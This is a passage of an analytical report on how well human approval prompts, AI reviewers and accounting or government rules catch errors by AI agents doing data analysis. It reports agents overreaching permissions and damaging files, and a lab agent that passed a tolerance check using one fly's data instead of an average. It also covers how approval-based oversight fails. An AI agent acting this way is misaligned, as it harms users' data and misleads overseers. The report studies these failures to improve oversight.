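Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply information or a correction in about 3% of turns. Users can only correct mistakes they notice, and the director of the imaginary shop would have no reason to interrupt a query without DISTINCT, because it finishes quickly and returns a normal-looking number.

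In agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Errors build up over many steps, so people seem to be least involved where mistakes are most likely. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It also can't see reviews done after the agent has finished. Business intelligence makes up no more than a few percent of these actions, and software engineering nearly half.

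A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. In data analysis, users can miss planning decisions that an agent makes during execution. For example, the agent may choose a rule for "active customer" while writing the query, when the user thinks the planning is over.

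Writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, so future logs may reveal more about analysts. But researchers will need a better measure of success. The study's evidence of success includes passed tests, saved code changes and explicit praise from the user, so a director's "perfect, thanks" would count even if it was a reply to the wrong figure of 400,000.

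### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In spring 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users click through prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user is catching harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. An attentive user refuses nine of the harmful requests and 21 harmless ones, perhaps because they would rather run those commands themselves. An inattentive user refuses one harmful request and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests.

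Data from OpenAI suggest that most requests deserve approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's coding agent, during work inside OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. A second AI model reviewed those 720 instead and approved 713, or 99%. The model can make mistakes, but it doesn't get bored, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are approving requests out of boredom.

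Planting a dangerous request and seeing who refuses it gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, told them only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

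The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone with a live database. Anthropic also published the result to support a change it was making anyway, which was to have a classifier approve actions by default. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't make people behave safely, but asks for independent confirmation of the company's claims about protection against hidden instructions.

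People supervise agents better when bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided on all 18 of an agent's actions approved 40% of the seven that went too far. The approval rate for such actions was 67% among participants who had written rules in advance and saw only the requests their rules did not settle.

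If one request in 100 is harmful and users catch 13.6% of those, they refuse one or two harmful requests in every 1,000. At a 97% approval rate, they refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests, so almost all the requests they refuse would be harmless.

People also let harmful actions through for reasons other than inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that damaged files. The approval process played a part in 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing its code, so even a careful reader can't tell what they are approving. The analysis covers only cases where files were damaged, so it can't show how often approvals go wrong.

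Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts, and the approval rate covers only the prompts that remain. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, often one so broad that it permits nearly anything. Trębacz et al. found that a sizable minority of colleagues allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any program it writes in that language.

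The time saved is harder to measure than the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, but that figure doesn't measure how much time the user saves. At businesses that have adopted the mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes, though the most productive programmers may be the most likely to turn it on.

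To find out how much of the approval rate is due to inattention, vendors could have independent experts grade the risk of a random sample of requests, then check whether users refuse the dangerous ones more often. They could also compare the time people take to respond with the length of the command, and count how often users undo something they approved. Anthropic has published one useful figure for comparison, which is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. People who readily approve commands will evidently still dispute what the agent should do. That is some reason for an analytics agent to state its definition of an active customer in the plan, although Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans contained a mistake.

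For data analysis, approval rates would be even less informative, because approving a harmless query is no check on its answer.

### Twice the output and no more reversals

Software companies also record what happens to finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year. Productivity was measured in pull requests, the code changes that developers propose and colleagues normally review before they take effect.

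Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Other things changed over the same period, and the main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

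Human review became much thinner in the meantime:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes had roughly tripled, so these figures imply that the number no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in code from 224 organisations, where people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of about eight percentage points.

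A change is reversed only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and do not rule out slower damage. The missing reviews may still have been worth little, or the AI reviewers may have replaced them adequately.

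The results don't apply well to data analysis. Faulty code often fails a test, crashes or annoys a customer, and people keep running it, so they have many chances to notice a fault. People rarely re-run last quarter's customer count unless they already doubt it. Developers can also undo a change in one recorded step, whereas a company has no comparable record of the slides and decisions that used a wrong figure. A lack of corrections doesn't show that figures are right, since Twitter's user count was wrong for three years before it was corrected. If the shop's analysts doubled their output and issued no more corrections than before, the figures might be as good as they were, or nobody might have had time to check them.

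### Agents in a biology laboratory

Fieldworkers can watch someone review an agent's work and notice things that a count of reversals would not show. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on routine analyses. The researchers write the tasks, run the agents, and examine the outputs and logs.

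Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The user states a goal, the agent's language model turns it into a plan, and its tools carry out the plan. Mistakes can occur in planning or execution even when the goal is clear.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The team found the error when they looked at how the agent had worked, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." Similarly, the shop's faulty query returned the correct 400,000 under Zalando's rule because two errors cancelled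 out.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first plots the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong early on. This check takes seconds, but it won't reveal that every label is off by one video frame, because the code still runs and the legs still alternate. An agent can introduce this error when it moves data between programming languages, since some number items from zero and others from one.

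The shop could use a similar quick check. Its active and inactive customers should add up to its total of 500,000. The query without DISTINCT returns 400,000 active customers, and adding the 200,000 inactive ones makes 600,000. The check reveals the double count, but it wouldn't catch a wrong definition of "active", because the two groups would still add up to the total.

The team also debated how much of the method to put in the instructions. Detailed instructions can solve the problem for the agent, which makes them a poor test of its ability, and they take up the scientist's time. Sparse ones leave the agent to choose the method. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones cost more because they used more tokens. A data team faces the same choice when it decides how much to document about each metric, but it isn't testing anyone, so it has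 no reason to hold back the answer.

These researchers were unusually good reviewers because they knew the correct method and were looking for faults. The cases show how errors escape notice, but Passi and Singh do not report how often the agents failed or how many failures the team overlooked. They argue more broadly that companies give users a pause button and then hold them responsible, without giving them the time, knowledge or authority to use it. The fly case supports the point about knowledge, since no approval prompt would have revealed which fly the agent was using.

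### Nine data scientists and two tools

An older interview study, *Investigating Interaction Modes and User Agency in Human-LLM Collaboration* (Guo, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to business data. Nine data scientists at a multinational company used two tools built on GPT-4 to investigate whether faults at one station of a production line contributed to faults at the next. One tool was a plain chat window, and users had to run the suggested code themselves. With the other, users described the data and received three versions of a plan, and the tool then wrote, ran and corrected the code on its own.

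With the chat window, participants saw every error message and pasted it back to the AI. The second tool handled most errors without showing them. Participants liked this, but it also removed a clue about which parts of the analysis had given the AI trouble. Some participants chose the first plan offered, saying they lacked time.

Participants ran the code themselves, but this did not show them whether the answer was right. One said of the chat tool, "I don't know how to trust it without actually redoing all the work myself". Guo and colleagues did not measure how many mistakes people caught with either tool, and the tools differed in structure as well as in control. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a better model does not necessarily reduce the effort of checking that this participant described, which is the *r* in the review inequality.

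### What data teams say, and what the logs record

Companies that sell data tools ran two recent surveys of data professionals about AI. dbt Labs' *2026 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2026) surveyed 363 people between December 2025 and February 2026, of whom 73% were practitioners and 27% managers or executives. It found 71% "concerned about hallucinated or incorrect data reaching stakeholders". In its press release, dbt Labs (2026) called this "a top concern", which is a stronger claim, since people can be concerned about a problem without ranking it among their top concerns.

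The same survey found that 72% prioritise AI-assisted coding, while only 24% prioritise AI-assisted pipeline management, which includes testing and quality controls. The 24% are people who want AI to help with the checking, so the figure doesn't measure how many teams check AI output. A team that tests everything by hand would not be counted. dbt Labs sells software for defining and testing data, so it benefits if readers worry about the gap.

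The other survey, in Observable's *State of BI and Data Analytics 2026* (2026), asked data practitioners in late 2025 how confident they were that the AI insights in their existing business intelligence tools were accurate and reliable. Only 10% were somewhat or very confident. The remaining 90% includes people who felt neutral, so it overstates distrust. Observable, which sells a data visualisation product, blames the low confidence on tools that don't show how they reached an answer.

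Neither result shows how often people open and read a query. Worried people may check queries more often, or they may worry because they have no time to check them.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly about behaviour, though they studied software practitioners, interviewing 18 and surveying another 115. Participants said their permission decisions depend on how risky an action is, how far it reaches, whether it fits the task and where the agent is running. The decisions they describe sound more selective than a 97% approval rate and a rule that allows every Python program to run.

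Both accounts can be true. Someone may think hard about risk when they choose a mode or write a rule, but hardly at all by the hundredth prompt. People who volunteer for an interview about permissions may also be more careful than most. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference, which is a good reason for a product not to turn them into a permanent "Always allow". They also cite an eye-tracking study that found a difference between how reviewers said they would treat AI-written code and how they actually read it.

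The surveys and the logs also cover different people and different kinds of check. A data scientist can distrust an agent's answers and still approve all its harmless queries. A researcher would have to question and observe the same users to find out whether they act on their distrust. Logs would show whether users opened the query behind an answer, but not whether they understood it, and would not record a user comparing the figure with a dashboard in another window. Interviews could fill in some of that, though people may misremember what they did or try to seem careful.

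A company can't use either source to count the errors that nobody noticed. It would still have to recompute a sample of answers, and it could then look up which of the wrong ones users had questioned.

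## Rules and standards on checking AI-assisted analysis

Companies can mostly decide how carefully to check a figure for an internal meeting. They have less freedom when they use an analysis to choose employees or report to investors, and British civil servants have even less. The rules for these cases have different requirements, and one figure from the imaginary shop helps to compare them.

Suppose the shop's shares are listed in the United States. Every order is worth $50, and the shop records revenue when it ships the goods, then deducts returns. An analyst asks an agent under auto-approve for the revenue of the quarter that ended on 1 February 2026. The right answer is $10 million, from the 200,000 December orders that customers kept. The agent correctly leaves out cancellations and returns, but it counts orders by the date they were placed. It therefore includes the 100,000 orders of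 31 January, which shipped two days after the quarter ended, and reports $15 million. The software approves every step because the agent has only read data.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its duty of human oversight applies only to systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

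- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

An approval prompt and a stop button mainly help with the last two. To interpret the $15 million correctly, an overseer would have to know which date the agent used and which date the shop's accounting policy requires.

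Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. The Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, and a supplier might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen. A warning may not help much, since many people in the experiments who missed errors had been looking for them.

Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a more autonomous system needs stronger oversight, but the article doesn't forbid any level of autonomy. It requires an actual check of a result only for certain biometric systems, where two competent people must each confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. For other high-risk systems, it requires that people be able to check results. The organisation also has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with suitable competence,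 training and authority.

Whether a tool is high-risk depends largely on its use. The high-risk list includes employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. If the shop's agent ranked applicants for a warehouse job, or scored customers who wanted to pay in instalments, Article 14 would probably apply. It usually doesn't cover an ordinary sales dashboard or the quarterly revenue figure. It probably wouldn't cover a chart of the number of job applicants each month either, but such borderline cases are harder to judge. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A company could move from an unregulated use to a high-risk one by asking the agent a different question, without changing any settings.

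These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the law firm Cobalt gives a new date of 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

### US rules on financial reporting

American rules on company accounts already apply to the revenue figure, although they weren't written with AI agents in mind. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of US-listed companies. Its *AS 2201* covers audits of internal control, the procedures a company uses to keep its financial reports reliable. Management is responsible for these procedures and must acknowledge this to the auditor in writing.

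The auditor has to evaluate how the company prepares its quarterly and annual statements, including how much it relies on information technology. But the auditor doesn't need to gather evidence for each quarter separately. It's possible that nobody outside the shop will look at the query behind this figure, so the shop can't leave that check to its auditor.

Whoever performs a control must have "the necessary authority and competence" to do it effectively. An analyst who can read SQL but doesn't know when the shop records revenue would approve a well-written query that uses the wrong date. A finance manager who knows the revenue rule but can't read the query might also miss the mistake, unless somebody explained the query or compared the result with shipping records.

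Comparing the total with last quarter's may not be enough either. A check meant to make up for a weak control must be precise enough to catch an error that would matter to the accounts. For example, a finance chief who would accept any total between $8 million and $16 million would miss a wrong figure within that range.

The standard also ranks the evidence that a control works, from weakest to strongest: asking people about it, watching them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking the analyst "Did you check this?" is never enough to show that the control works.

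An auditor can find a serious weakness even if no figure was wrong, because severity depends on whether the controls could reasonably fail to catch an error and how large that error could be. This test is stricter than counting corrections, so the shop could fail it even in a quarter when the agent happened to report the correct figure, $10 million.

The standard generally treats an automated control as less risky than one that depends on a person, provided the company's general controls over its technology are effective. That makes sense for software that runs the same calculation every quarter, but it fits agents badly because an agent may write a new query each time. The shop could avoid this problem by having the agent write the query once, having a competent person review it, and then running the saved version.

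The standard covers financial statements, so it applies to the shop's revenue but usually not to its number of active customers, even if the shop publishes both. Other disclosure rules still apply to the customer count.

Regulators have so far added little specific to AI. Fieldguide, an audit software company, wrote in 2026 that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had issued no standard or staff guidance on AI and that its technology project was still at the research stage. When the board consulted on its priorities that spring, one member invited comments on updating audit standards for AI, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*.

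The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, has also relied on existing rules. In December 2026 its chief accountant's office published a statement on AI in financial reporting. *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, reports that under the statement current laws and control frameworks still apply, and management can't pass its responsibility to a technology supplier. The office finds that companies mainly use AI for work such as accounting research and document review, but some have begun to use it in closing their accounts and in internal control.

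### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, offers more detailed advice. Many companies follow its general framework for internal control. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, written for COSO by Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026), applies that framework to generative AI. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) notes that such guidance supports the framework but doesn't have the same authority.

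Emett and colleagues advise companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation. They also distinguish between relying on an AI and just using it. If the shop's finance manager approves the $15 million after reading only the agent's answer, the shop is relying on the AI. It should then keep evidence to the same standard as for any other financial control, including the prompt, the configuration, the model version, the reason for choosing a particular sample to check and what happened to any exceptions. If the manager instead recomputes the figure independently or checks a sample, and documents the review, the shop may need less evidence about the AI.

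A small sample would work well here. A third of the 300,000 orders behind the agent's figure belong to the next quarter. If the manager checked the shipping dates of ten random orders, the chance of finding at least one from the next quarter would be about 98%. If only 1% of the orders belonged to the next quarter, the chance would be about 10%, so errors that affect fewer orders need a larger sample or a review of the query.

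In one of COSO's example cases, an accounting team used AI to record expected expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI failed to record the monthly cost. An approval prompt would not have revealed the error, because the AI never made an entry for anyone to approve or refuse. The team found the gap when it compared actual and expected figures at the end of the month.

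Corporate controllers and accounting chiefs wrote a similar guide, Financial Executives International's *AI Framework* (2026). It offers four kinds of check: human review at chosen points, tests with known answers, comparison with a second model, and monitoring for unusual results. It also allows more automation as a system proves reliable. The framework focuses on outcomes because companies can't easily audit how an AI model works internally. For data analysis, this focus leaves out a useful check, since people can read an agent's query even if they can't inspect the model that wrote it.

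### The Aqua Book

*The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, is the British government's guidance on checking analysis. It replaces a 2015 edition and adds advice on AI. It is written for government, so the shop would follow it only by choice, but it is the closest of these texts to the everyday work of a data team.

Its basic rule is "All analysis shall be assured", where "shall" marks a requirement without exceptions. Another government guide, *Quality assuring analysis*, extends the checks even to "back-of-napkin-type calculations". How much checking an analysis needs depends on its complexity and on the business risk, which combines the likelihood of an error with its effect. New methods need more assurance than familiar ones, and an analysis needs more assurance when it is the only basis for a decision than when it is one piece of evidence among many.

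This is close to the reasoning behind the review inequality, in which the average loss from an unchecked answer is *p·C*. Under the inequality, though, an answer may need no review, for example when the director is just curious. The Aqua Book allows a very light check in such a case, but still requires somebody other than the analyst to do it.

The book divides the work among four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. In simple work one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. If the sales director asks the agent a question and clicks Allow at every prompt, no independent person has checked anything. A second AI model could help the assurer but not replace them, because each role must have one accountable person.

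For the revenue figure, the commissioner might be the director and the assurer might be a colleague in finance. The assurer would check that the query does what the analyst intended and that the result suits its purpose. The second check matters more here because a query that adds up orders by order date can have no technical faults and still not measure the quarter's revenue.

The book expects analysts to keep logs of their data, assumptions and decisions. The entry for a decision should state who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. An assurer could compare the query with an entry such as "we count revenue on the shipping date".

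The book advises analysts who rerun an analysis to focus on version control and the new data and parameters. A saved query therefore takes less work to check each quarter. If the agent writes a new query every time, the assurer can't assume that last quarter's review still applies.

### Would an approval log be enough?

| | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | US financial reporting | Aqua Book, if the shop adopts it |
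|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check the revenue figure | Nobody, since this use isn't high-risk | Competent people under management's responsibility; the auditor tests important controls | An assurer who is not the analyst |
| Record needed | None | Evidence that the controls work, with more detail about the AI if the company relies on it | Data, assumptions, decisions, checks and sign-off |
| Would an approval log suffice? | Article 14 doesn't require one here | No | No |

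The approval log in this case would show that the agent requested a read-only query and that a classifier allowed it. If the analyst had clicked Allow instead, the log would contain a person's name, but no evidence that anyone had compared the order date with the shop's accounting policy.

The log would be useful as part of a fuller record. In Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025), an SEC official names the ability to retrace an AI's steps as a key safeguard. To retrace those steps, the shop would also need the query, the data the AI read, the result and a note of who reviewed them against which rule. It would also need reliable shipping records. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) concerns electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its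 auditor, such as purchase orders. Auditors must test whether the company has modified this information, or test its controls for handling it. An agent that "cleans" such records before adding them up could therefore create more work for the auditor, even if its total is right.

These rules apply to what happens before the company publishes the figure, and none of them stops the shop from using auto-approve to produce it. The analyst could let the agent work without any approval prompts, as long as a competent colleague then checked the result and kept evidence of the check.

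### Who may change the setting

Article 14, AS 2201 and the Aqua Book don't specify which employee may switch an agent from asking first to auto-approve. A team following the Aqua Book could record the change in its decisions log. A company's general controls over technology may cover the setting, but only if the company treats it as something to control rather than a personal preference.

COSO's guidance comes closest to an answer. In it, Emett and colleagues recommend that the people who configure an AI should not be the ones who approve or review its outputs. Their example is an agent that posts entries to the accounts by itself when its confidence is above a set threshold. When a company changes the threshold, it should get approval from more than one person, log the evidence and check a sample of entries afterwards. They also warn of "threshold creep", in which a company automates too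 much as the threshold shifts.

Their example concerns a threshold, but the same reasoning applies to an approval mode. That reasoning is easier to put into practice in CoCo, where administrators can block the loosest mode, than in Genie Code, where the analyst who reviews the answer can also choose the mode.

The benefit of such a lock depends on what the agent can do. If the agent can post entries to the accounts, someone other than its user should control the mode. If it can only read data, the lock would not have prevented the $15 million figure, and the shop would do better to control who can change the saved revenue query and the definition it uses.
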